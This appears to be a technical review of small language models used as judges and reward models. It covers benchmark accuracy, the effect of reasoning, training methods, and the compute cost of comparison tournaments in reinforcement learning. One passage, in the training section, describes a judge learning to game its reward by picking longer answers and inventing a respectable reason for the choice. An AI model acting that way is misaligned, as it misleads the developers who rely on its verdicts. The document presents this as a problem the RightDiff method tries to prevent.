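Laddha and colleagues tested their 16 small judges on problems from eight sets, covering maths, science and general reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the judges. The judges marked each solution as correct or incorrect. Most did this twice, once in at most ten tokens and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Each setting required 64,824 verdicts. A program worked out the right verdict by checking the solution's final answer. The table shows the accuracy of ten of the judges.

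| Judge | Ten-token verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 88.96% | 87.43% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.15% | 65.53% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 79.76% | 81.77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.79% | 83.70% |
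| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 88.22% | 87.61% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 89.55% | 87.17% |

With each model in its better setting, Qwen3's score rises 11.4 points from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters but only 1.7 points from 4 to 14 billion. Phi-4-mini beats a Llama model twice its size.

This test was easier than most judging because the prompt included the correct answer. In maths, a judge could often decide by checking whether two numbers matched. In at least one of the maths sets, the two models solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that called every solution correct would have scored about 89%.

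Size matters more when the judge has no answer key. Jayarao and colleagues tested the three smallest Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where the judge has to pick the better of two answers with no key. When the models didn't reason first, their average accuracy from smallest to largest was 51.9%, 67.6% and 79.1%, so the smallest was barely better than guessing.

A judge's size also doesn't reliably predict which subjects it judges well. With ten-token verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on maths but 58.7% on general reasoning. The gap was only about 10 points for Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3 models. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's training may have included a lot of maths.

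Phi-4, the best judge of correctness, fell to ninth place when the judges rated 80 conversations from 1 to 5. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.21 with reference scores from two large models, but this may only mean that Phi-4 rates differently from those models. On 1,600 summaries that people had rated, it came first, with a correlation of 0.52.

### When does reasoning help?

Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Because the same model can run with or without it, Jayarao and colleagues could measure the effect of reasoning directly. They also tried four ways of helping the judge without it:

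- showing it seven example pairs with the correct verdicts
- giving it a rubric for the type of task
- giving it a reference answer written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- combining three verdicts on each pair

The table shows the average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories, and the computation the 4-billion-parameter judge needed compared with a plain verdict.

| Method | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation at 4 billion |
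| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain verdict | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts combined | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning was the most accurate method at every size, and it made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge nearly as accurate as the 4-billion one giving plain verdicts. Examples required a lot of extra computation because the judge had to process them before every verdict. A server can often store and reuse that computation, so examples may add less in practice. Combining three verdicts helped little, probably because a judge that misreads a pair tends to repeat its mistake.

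The benefit of reasoning depended on the task. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest of the three models from 77.1% to 96.1% on maths and coding and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult conversations, but by only one point on easy conversations. On safety questions, rubrics led to higher accuracy (95.3%) than reasoning (87.7%). The rubrics spelled out what counts as a proper refusal, which a judge can't work out by reasoning. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge did worse with a rubric (44.0%) than without one (47.8%), although the paper describes the advantage of rubrics as consistent across sizes.

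Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to mislead. It gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 91% of pairs with reasoning and 83% without. When another model had padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

Laddha and colleagues, however, found that on maths, ten-token verdicts were more accurate than those reached after long reasoning for 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways, often by 2 to 7 points. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 did better with long reasoning. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

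The answer key probably explains why the two studies disagree about maths. A judge without a key has to solve the problem, or at least find the error, and reasoning helps with both. If the key is in the prompt, the judge only has to compare final answers, and reasoning gives it more chances to change a right verdict to a wrong one. The prompts differed too. For short verdicts, Laddha and colleagues told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is also what the program checked. A judge that reasoned through a solution might reject a correct answer because of a faulty step, and this would count as a mistake.

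Reasoning can also make a judge more sensitive to its instructions. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with reasoning but only from 88.2% to 86.9% with ten-token verdicts. Even with short verdicts, an instruction to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, though it barely changed Qwen3-14B's.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps a judge rate open-ended answers. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, agreed with the two large models about conversations much more closely than Phi-4 did (0.57 against 0.21), but it did slightly worse on the summaries that people had rated (0.48 against 0.52).

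A reasoning judge also needs enough tokens to finish its reply. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one judge's score on the hard pairs of JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens. Some of its replies ended before they reached a verdict.

### Two ways to train a judge

Developers can train a small judge on pairs of answers where the better one is known. To make a reward model, they replace the part of a language model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Such a model is fast and almost unaffected by the order of the answers, but it gives no reasons for its scores.

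The other option is to train a judge that writes a verdict. This usually takes more steps:

1. A model writes judgments of the pairs, often with reasons.
2. A program discards the judgments that picked the wrong answer.
3. The small judge learns to reproduce the rest.
4. In many recent projects, the judge then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several judgments of each pair and earns a reward for correct verdicts.

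Early trained judges mostly imitated larger models. JudgeLM had versions with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Prometheus 2 had a 7-billion-parameter version and a larger one that combined eight models of that size. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers later moved to larger datasets, and then to reinforcement learning on small ones.

The FARE judges learn from 2.5 million examples without a teacher. The judge writes four judgments of each example, a program keeps one of the correct ones at random, and the judge trains on it before moving on to new examples. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also suggests that a small judge can do without a larger teacher. It compared tool-using judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those trained without a teacher's judgments beat those trained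 with them on four of six benchmarks when rating and on three of six when comparing.

A reward for correct verdicts alone can teach a judge shortcuts. If the better answer is often longer, the judge may learn to choose the longer one and then invent a respectable reason. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, tried to prevent this by also rewarding the reasons. Their judge first lists the differences between two answers and labels each as relevant or not. It then turns the relevant ones into a rubric, applies the rubric and gives its verdict. The reward is

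R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference reasons / number of reference reasons).

If there are three reference reasons and the judge's first three points fully match two of them, a correct verdict scores 2/3 and a wrong one scores 0. The program ignores any further points, so the judge can't raise its score by listing more differences.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors when the style of the answers varies. Chen and colleagues say it surpasses all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of 2025. The Skywork version built on the same Qwen3-8B model scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench.

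### Good data matters more than more data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They started from 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small share of the pairs, using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. The process focused on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong.

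A model trained on about 290,000 carefully chosen pairs, from an early version of the data with 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the first model. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

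The next table compares seven of these reward models with larger general models. JudgeBench scores are averages over knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, mostly uses four answers per prompt. The figures for the two largest Qwen models come from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose developers were choosing a judge for training, and the rest come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

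| Model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6 billion | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7 billion | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4 billion | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8 billion | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 1 billion | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3 billion | 74.7% | 69.2% |
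| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8 billion | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | – |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | – | 86.2% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 76.5% | 84.0% |

The best small reward model in the table beats every large model on RewardBench 2 but trails two large models on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini got every coding pair right, compared with 79% for the reward model, which can't reason before it gives a score. The reward model did better on knowledge questions, with 77% against o3-mini's 68%.

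The starting model also matters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 versions were trained on the same data, but the Llama version scores about six points higher on both benchmarks. But in the test by Laddha and colleagues, where neither model had special training, Qwen3-8B was the better judge. How well a model judges from a prompt alone may therefore be a poor guide to how good a reward model it will become.

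Specialised training data can make up for a model's smaller size. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter reward model for code that scored 82.9% on RM-Bench, against 81.5% for a general reward model twice its size. The higher benchmark score didn't make it more useful for choosing the best of eight programs, where it did slightly worse than the larger model (39.8 against 41.2).

### Judges that write verdicts still trail on hard pairs

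Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested the models below on JudgeBench and counted a judge as right only if it picked the better answer in both orders of the pair. This makes the benchmark harder, and a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

| Judge | Trained to judge? | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J1, 8 billion | Yes | 42.0% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion | Yes | 46.9% |
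| CompassJudger, 14 billion | Yes | 50.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | No | 52.3% |
| FARE, 8 billion | Yes | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 59.4% |
| J1, 70 billion | Yes | 60.0% |
| FARE, 20 billion | Yes | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | No | 84.9% |

Qwen3-8B, which was not trained as a judge, beat several models that were. Many of those were built on older language models, and the general improvement in newer models seems to have outweighed the benefit of judge training. FARE's 8-billion-parameter judge scored only 3.4 points higher than Qwen3-8B. Size still matters on these pairs, as the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 18 points higher than the 8-billion one.

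A newer small judge has narrowed the gap to large models. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several strong models judge pairs of answers, discuss their disagreements and reach a joint verdict. They trained Qwen3-14B to write out such a discussion by itself, using about 8,500 discussions that had ended in the right verdict. The trained model scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, or 68.0% when it had to be right with the answers in either order. The main results don't include Qwen3-14B before this training, so they don't show how much the discussions helped.

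### The same items for every judge

Scores from different papers can be hard to compare, even for the same model. Qwen3-8B scored 50.6% on RewardBench 2 in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), 67.5% in Nandakishore's *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), and at most 32.2% in a test of 13 small models by Wang, Brahman and colleagues. Prompts, token limits and the choice of categories can change the result. Judges that only compare two answers often have no score on this benchmark because it doesn't suit them, as *CE-RM* (2026) points out.

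Nandakishore's test is useful because three of its judges assessed the same items under the same rules.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 67.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 73.2% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 87.6% | 76.4% |

Replacing Qwen3-8B with a Qwen3 model four times as large added 5.7 points on RewardBench 2 and almost nothing on JudgeBench. Replacing it with a trained reward model added 20.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 15.3 on JudgeBench. The Qwen3 models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had to answer within 64 tokens and so couldn't reason. Reasoning would probably have helped them most on JudgeBench, because it includes maths and coding problems.

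The reward model was also less biased by answer order and length. Reordering the answers changed its choice on 0.2% of items, compared with 21.9% for Qwen3-8B. When the better answer was shorter, the reward model wrongly chose the longer one 8% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B.

### Do several small judges make a better one?

Laddha and colleagues formed every possible panel of three from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone. The standard error of such a score is about 0.12 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance, and the panel needs three times as many calls. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, so these judges evidently made most of their mistakes on the same solutions.

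Debate made the results worse. Three judges exchanged criticisms for up to five rounds and could revise their verdicts. Debates between three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.0%, slightly less than the 87.8% it scored alone. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think a confident but wrong judge can persuade the others to abandon a correct verdict.

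A panel may work better if reliable judges count for more. *Who can we trust?* adds a number σ_k for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k)).

A larger σ means a less reliable judge. If one answer is stronger by 1, a judge with σ = 1 should prefer it with probability 0.73, and a judge with σ = 2 should prefer it with probability 0.62. The second judge's preferences also have half as much influence on the estimated strengths. The program estimates every σ from the comparisons alone, without human labels. Judges with fewer cycles in their preferences tend to get a lower σ.

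With eight small judges ranking summaries, this weighting raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505. But Gemma-2-9B reached 0.504 by itself, so anyone with enough human labels to identify the best judge could use that one and skip the other seven. Weighting is more useful when there are no labels, because it limits the damage a poor judge can do.

Weighting also helped more when the judges were less consistent. When the program ranked replies in a conversation by how engaging they were, using the judges' verdicts rather than their probabilities, weighting raised the correlation from 0.626 to 0.674. The method can't detect a bias that most judges share, so if they all consistently prefer longer answers, it will treat them as reliable.

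### Passing difficult cases to a larger judge

Another way to combine judges is to let a small one decide the easy cases and send the rest to a larger one. This saves money only if the small judge is often right and its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

Nandakishore tested this with CLM, an 8-billion-parameter judge that compares numerical representations of the answers instead of writing a verdict. Qwen3-32B decided instead whenever CLM's confidence fell below a threshold. Nandakishore set the threshold so that the two judges together kept at least 97% of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a separate set of items.

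The system passed 92% to 100% of the cases on, so it saved almost nothing. CLM was right on only 55% of RewardBench pairs and 48% of JudgeBench pairs, which left few verdicts worth keeping. Its confidence was too high at first, and a simple correction brought it close to its real accuracy, but a judge that correctly reports a 55% chance of being right still has to pass the case on. On RewardBench, the combined system scored 85.4%, hardly more than the 84.8% it got by passing on the same share of cases at random.

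A more accurate first judge might do much better. Qwen3-8B was right on 78% of the RewardBench pairs, but Nandakishore didn't test it as the first judge. It could also pass the larger judge only the pairs where its verdict changes with the order of the answers, about a fifth of them. The larger judge also has to be better at the task. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B was only 0.4 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so passing cases up to it would have gained very little.

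## What does judging cost in reinforcement learning?

Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers, in both orders, takes seven times as many calls as rating each answer once, and the judge reads almost 13 times as much text. A small judge that compares can therefore use more compute than a large judge that rates. Anchors and tournaments avoid many of these comparisons, and some of these methods train a policy about as well as comparing all pairs. Another solution is to train a judge on comparisons but use it to rate answers.

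### Five ways to judge eight answers

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each of the eight answers has 800. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the computation is roughly

2 × parameters × tokens read.

The table shows the cost of judging one group, in units of 10^14 operations.

| Format | Calls | Tokens read | Judge with 4 billion parameters | Judge with 32 billion parameters |
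| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 8 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 50,400 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 100,800 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| One anchor, both orders | 16 | 28,800 | 2.3 | 18.4 |
| One list | 1 | 6,600 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

Comparing all pairs in both orders with the small judge takes about 8.1 × 10^14 operations, while rating the answers with the large judge takes 5.1 × 10^14. The small judge therefore uses 1.6 times as many operations, even though it has an eighth of the parameters. Comparing each answer only with a single anchor reduces the small judge's total to 2.3 × 10^14, less than half of what the large judge's ratings take. This total assumes 16 calls, with an anchor from outside the group. If the anchor is one of the eight answers, 14 calls are enough.

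A single list uses the fewest tokens, and a ranking of eight answers implies the results of all 28 pairs. In simulations, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) found that these implied results produced worse rankings than the same number of real comparisons, but better rankings for the same total effort. However, small judges often handle lists badly, and rotating the list to counter position bias raises the total to 52,800 tokens.

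Servers can reduce this computation by storing the results for the start of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins with the same text. For ratings, this saves only rereading the question. For comparisons, it also saves much of the work of reading the first answer, because each answer comes first in seven of the 56 calls. The small judge then processes 51,400 tokens instead of 100,800, which reduces its computation to 4.1 × 10^14 operations. The large judge's ratings fall to about the same amount, 4.2 × 10^14.

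Always putting the anchor first reduces the token count further. Eight comparisons then require 7,400 tokens, hardly more than the 6,600 for eight ratings. Position bias does less harm here than usual, because all eight answers appear second and a constant bias affects them equally. But a judge that strongly favours the first position might choose the anchor all eight times.

Written reasoning adds computation that the server can't avoid this way. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens before each verdict, comparing all pairs in both orders requires 56,000 extra tokens and rating requires 8,000. Without stored computation, the totals are 12.5 × 10^14 operations for the small judge's comparisons and 10.2 × 10^14 for the large judge's ratings. The difference in time may be larger than the difference in operations, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one by one.

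By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it writes and six for each token it trains on. A policy with 7 billion parameters would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^14 operations to write the eight answers and learn from them. Comparing all pairs of answers in both orders takes more than twice as many operations, even with the small judge.

### Knockouts and single references

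A knockout tournament is a simple way to reduce the number of calls to the judge. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses one to pick the best of many answers, with judges of 7 and 32 billion parameters. A program pairs the answers at random, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners advance. Each comparison removes one answer, so eight answers need seven comparisons over three rounds.

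A knockout provides little information about the answers other than the winner. If each win earns a point, the eight answers always get 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. The second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round. If it does, it finishes with no points, and GRPO gives it the same advantage as the worst answer (−0.83).

The judge's mistakes also matter more in a knockout, because one wrong verdict removes a good answer. If the judge is right in 90% of matches, the best answer wins all three of its matches 73% of the time. If the judge is right in 70%, this falls to 34%. For reinforcement learning, *Reward Reasoning Model* instead compares all pairs, or a sample of them, and turns the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess and are closely related to the Bradley–Terry model.

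Comparing every answer with one reference also takes seven comparisons. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used this approach to train a policy for creative writing. Their method is called BRPO (Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization):

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. A program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge, a trained version of Qwen3-32B, compares each of the other answers with the reference and scores both from 0 to 10.
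4. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and any other gets −1. The program uses these values directly, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

The reference improves along with the policy, as HIPPO's anchors do, but narrow and clear wins earn the same reward.

Jia and colleagues say that the advantages average zero, because a random reference should win as often as it loses. This isn't true if the judge votes more than once, since an answer then has to win every vote to earn 1. If two votes disagree on 40% of pairs and the other pairs split evenly between wins and losses, only 30% of answers earn 1, and the average advantage is −0.4. Training would then discourage most of what the policy writes.

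*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes BRPO as combining the efficiency of ratings with the better signal of comparisons. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that BRPO's developers didn't measure how much performance is lost by taking this shortcut.

A judge's probabilities can preserve more information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a method in which the policy writes an extra answer, the reference, by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). The reward for each sampled answer is the judge's probability that it is better than the reference, so two answers that both beat the reference can earn different rewards, such as 0.6 and 0.9. Scoring eight sampled answers takes eight judge calls, or 16 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

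### Repeating the tournament

Repeating a knockout with a new draw gives unlucky answers another chance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, turned this into a reward:

1. A program shuffles eight answers and splits them into pairs or groups of four.
2. The judge picks one winner from each pair, or two from each group of four, according to a rubric. Each winner gets a point and goes on to the next round.
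3. The tournament ends when one answer remains, or two with groups of four.
4. The program repeats the tournament with a new draw, adds up each answer's points and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports using web searches. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which also graded the final test. The table shows results for tournaments between pairs. The training times cover the first pass through the data.

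| Reward | Calls per prompt | Training time | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, average of five methods | 8 | 11.48 hours | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 hours | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.65 hours | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.91 hours | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.77 hours | 52.28 | 47.81 |
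| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.05 hours | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After the first pass, comparing all pairs scored 7.27 points above the average for ratings. Using three knockouts scored another 6.03 points higher, with a quarter fewer calls and 24% less training time than comparing all pairs.

The average understates how well the best of the five rating methods did. That method scored 42.79 after one pass and 50.71 after two, slightly higher than comparing all pairs. Ratings can also take more calls than the table suggests, because three of the five methods made a separate call for each criterion in the rubric. With five to seven criteria, that is 40 to 56 calls per prompt.

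The evidence that knockouts are better than comparing all pairs is weak. Three knockouts were best after the first pass but worse than a single knockout after the second. Each result comes from one training run, so differences of several points could be due to chance. When Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the policies from the first pass, the lead of three knockouts over all pairs shrank from 6.03 points to 3.21. On a set of medical questions, three knockouts scored 51.56, all pairs 51.69 and the best rating method 50.55.

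Yang and colleagues also used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge during training. It has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation as a small judge. After two passes, policies trained on tournaments scored 49.28 to 55.75, compared with 47.65 for the better of two rating methods.

The number of calls is a poor guide to training time in this experiment. One knockout needs about as many calls as rating but took five times as long. Going from one knockout to four added 21 calls but only 13.4 hours, so most of the extra time over rating must have another cause. A knockout can't start until all the answers are ready, and each round has to wait for the one before. Differences in report length could also have contributed.

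Calls also vary in length. The highest score after two passes, 55.09, came from eight runs of a tournament with groups of four. This took only 24 calls, but each call contained four answers. If each answer were 800 tokens long, the judge would read 81,600 tokens, compared with 50,400 for comparing all 28 pairs in one order.

### Seeded brackets

Sports tournaments often keep the strongest players apart in the early rounds by seeding them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, applied this idea to groups of answers:

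1. The policy writes one answer by greedy decoding and seven by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the greedy answer and scores both. These scores give a provisional ranking.
3. A program draws a knockout bracket in which first meets eighth, second meets seventh, and so on.
4. The judge decides the seven matches. Answers that lose in the same round are ranked by their average score so far.
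5. The final ranking becomes a reward, from 1 for first place to 0 for last in equal steps.

This takes 14 comparisons, or 28 calls, because the judge sees every pair in both orders. Comparing all pairs takes 56.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with four others by training Qwen3-8B to plan trips, using Qwen3-Max, a much larger commercial model from Alibaba, as the judge. The Swiss system pairs answers with equal records in each round and eliminates none. Double elimination removes an answer after two losses. The last column shows how often the trained policy's plans beat a fixed set of plans from other models.

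| Tournament | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout used half as many comparisons as comparing all pairs and came within 0.4 points of it. The single-anchor design was 5.1 points behind, which gives a rough idea of what single-reference methods such as BRPO may lose. But the test had only 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about three points. The experiment shows that all five designs can train a policy, but it is too small to rank them reliably.

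*ArenaRL* also reports a much larger advantage for seeded knockouts over ratings. With groups of 16 answers, knockouts raised the win rate to 41.8%, while ordinary GRPO with ratings left it at 16.4%. This wasn't a fair test of the two formats, because the judge saw the policy's reasoning and its use of tools such as route planners when comparing answers, but only the final answer when rating them.

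### Using the judge only when an answer key can't decide

Another way to save calls is to judge fewer groups. In maths, an answer key can replace the judge for any group that contains both right and wrong answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they all get the same score and GRPO learns nothing from them. Developers often discard such groups and generate new ones. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead sent only these groups to a judge, which compared the reasoning in the answers.

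Their version with fewer comparisons judges each answer as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the group. The judge compares the new answer with the best, the worst and the middle answer so far. The first answer has no opponent, the second has one, the third has two and the other five have three each, so a group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 15 = 18 comparisons. The judge sees each pair in only one order, chosen at random.

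The answers face different opponents, so a program fits a Bradley–Terry model instead of using win rates, then rescales the answers' estimated strengths to run from 0 to 1.

The policy was Ministral-3-8B and the main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on six tests of maths, science and coding.

| Reward | Groups sent to the judge | Average calls per group | Average score |
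| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key only | 0% | 0 | 46.3 |
| Ratings for every group | 100% | 8 | 47.3 |
| All pairs for every group | 100% | 28 | 51.6 |
| Answer key, ratings for undecided groups | 47% | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Answer key, all pairs for undecided groups | 45% | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Answer key, three opponents for undecided groups | 43% | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Using the judge only for undecided groups saved more calls than any change of tournament format. Using ratings for only these groups worked almost as well as comparing all pairs in every group, and took about a seventh of the calls. Switching from ratings to comparisons then added 2.2 to 2.6 points.

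Using the judge also saved work elsewhere, because the program no longer discarded undecided groups. The version with three opponents generated half as many answers per training step as the version with only an answer key, and each step took 27% less time. These savings don't account for the hardware needed to run a judge with 685 billion parameters. The researchers also tried judges with 122 and 235 billion parameters, and both beat the answer key alone, but they didn't test a small judge.

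Judging wrong answers has its own risks. In one counting problem, the correct answer was 27 and the policy had written 41 and 20. The judge preferred 20, partly because it was closer to 27, but a closer number may just be a luckier guess.

### Training a judge to rate from comparisons

Ratings are cheaper to use in training, but comparisons are easier to collect from people. Song and colleagues therefore trained judges to give ratings using only data from comparisons. Their method, IRPM (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling), has four steps:

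1. The judge sees the better answer of a pair on its own, writes a critique and gives it a score from 0 to 10. It does this four times.
2. It does the same for the worse answer.
3. Each score for the better answer earns a reward of 1 if it is above the average score for the worse answer, and −1 otherwise. Scores for the worse answer earn 1 if they are below the average for the better one.
4. GRPO makes the critiques and scores that earned more reward more probable.

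Suppose the better answer gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 5, averaging 6.5, and the worse one gets 5, 6, 7 and 4, averaging 5.5. The better answer's 5 is below the worse answer's average, and the worse answer's 7 is above the better answer's average, so each earns −1. The other six scores earn 1. If people had called one answer "much better", each of its scores would have to be more than a point above the other answer's average to earn 1, and each of the other answer's scores more than a point below its average.

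The reward is deliberately the same for any gap beyond that margin. When the researchers rewarded larger gaps, the judge gave scores that were further and further apart until training collapsed.

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 21,000 pairs. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 69.0% to 74.9% for the smallest judge and from 72.7% to 76.7% for the 14-billion-parameter judge. To measure how much accuracy is lost by rating instead of comparing, they also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to compare, using the same number of training samples. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the comparing judges averaged 73.5% to 75.1%, and the rating judges scored 0.9 to 1.9 points lower.

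The researchers then used 32-billion-parameter judges to train Qwen2.5-7B. For each prompt, IRPM gave eight ratings, while the method from *Reward Reasoning Model* made 32 comparisons by matching each of eight answers with four opponents. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with IRPM, higher than with the comparing judge. The next table shows the time needed with an ordinary reward model, with IRPM and with RM-R1, another comparing judge.

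| Judge | Training the judge | Reinforcement learning | Total | Judging time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 s |
| RM-R1, comparing | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 s |
| IRPM, rating | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 s |

IRPM's judge took longer to train, but the policy then took less than half as long to train. The time saved grows if developers use the same judge to train several policies.

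An ordinary reward model takes even less compute because it writes no critique, but it can be less accurate. When trained on the same 21,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter reward model averaged 71.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.1% for IRPM. More training data can make up for the lower accuracy. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3-8B, which was trained on far more pairs, beat IRPM's judge of the same size by 3.4 points on JudgeBench and 4.7 on RM-Bench.

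### What should a fixed budget buy?

When a judge compares answers, using a larger model can improve accuracy more than adding votes, for about the same compute. *Reward Reasoning Model* had judges pick the best of 32 answers to maths and science questions. The 7-billion-parameter judge picked a correct answer 66.8% of the time with one vote per comparison and 68.2% with five. The 32-billion-parameter judge reached 77.4% with one vote. If both judges write about the same amount of reasoning per vote, five votes from the small judge take slightly more compute than one from the large judge.

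Averaging several ratings can be more worthwhile because it breaks ties. IRPM's 32-billion-parameter judge gave both answers the same score on 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two ratings reduced this to 2.3% and raised accuracy from 77.2% to 79.6%. By contrast, replacing the 14-billion-parameter judge with the 32-billion one more than doubled the compute but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points.

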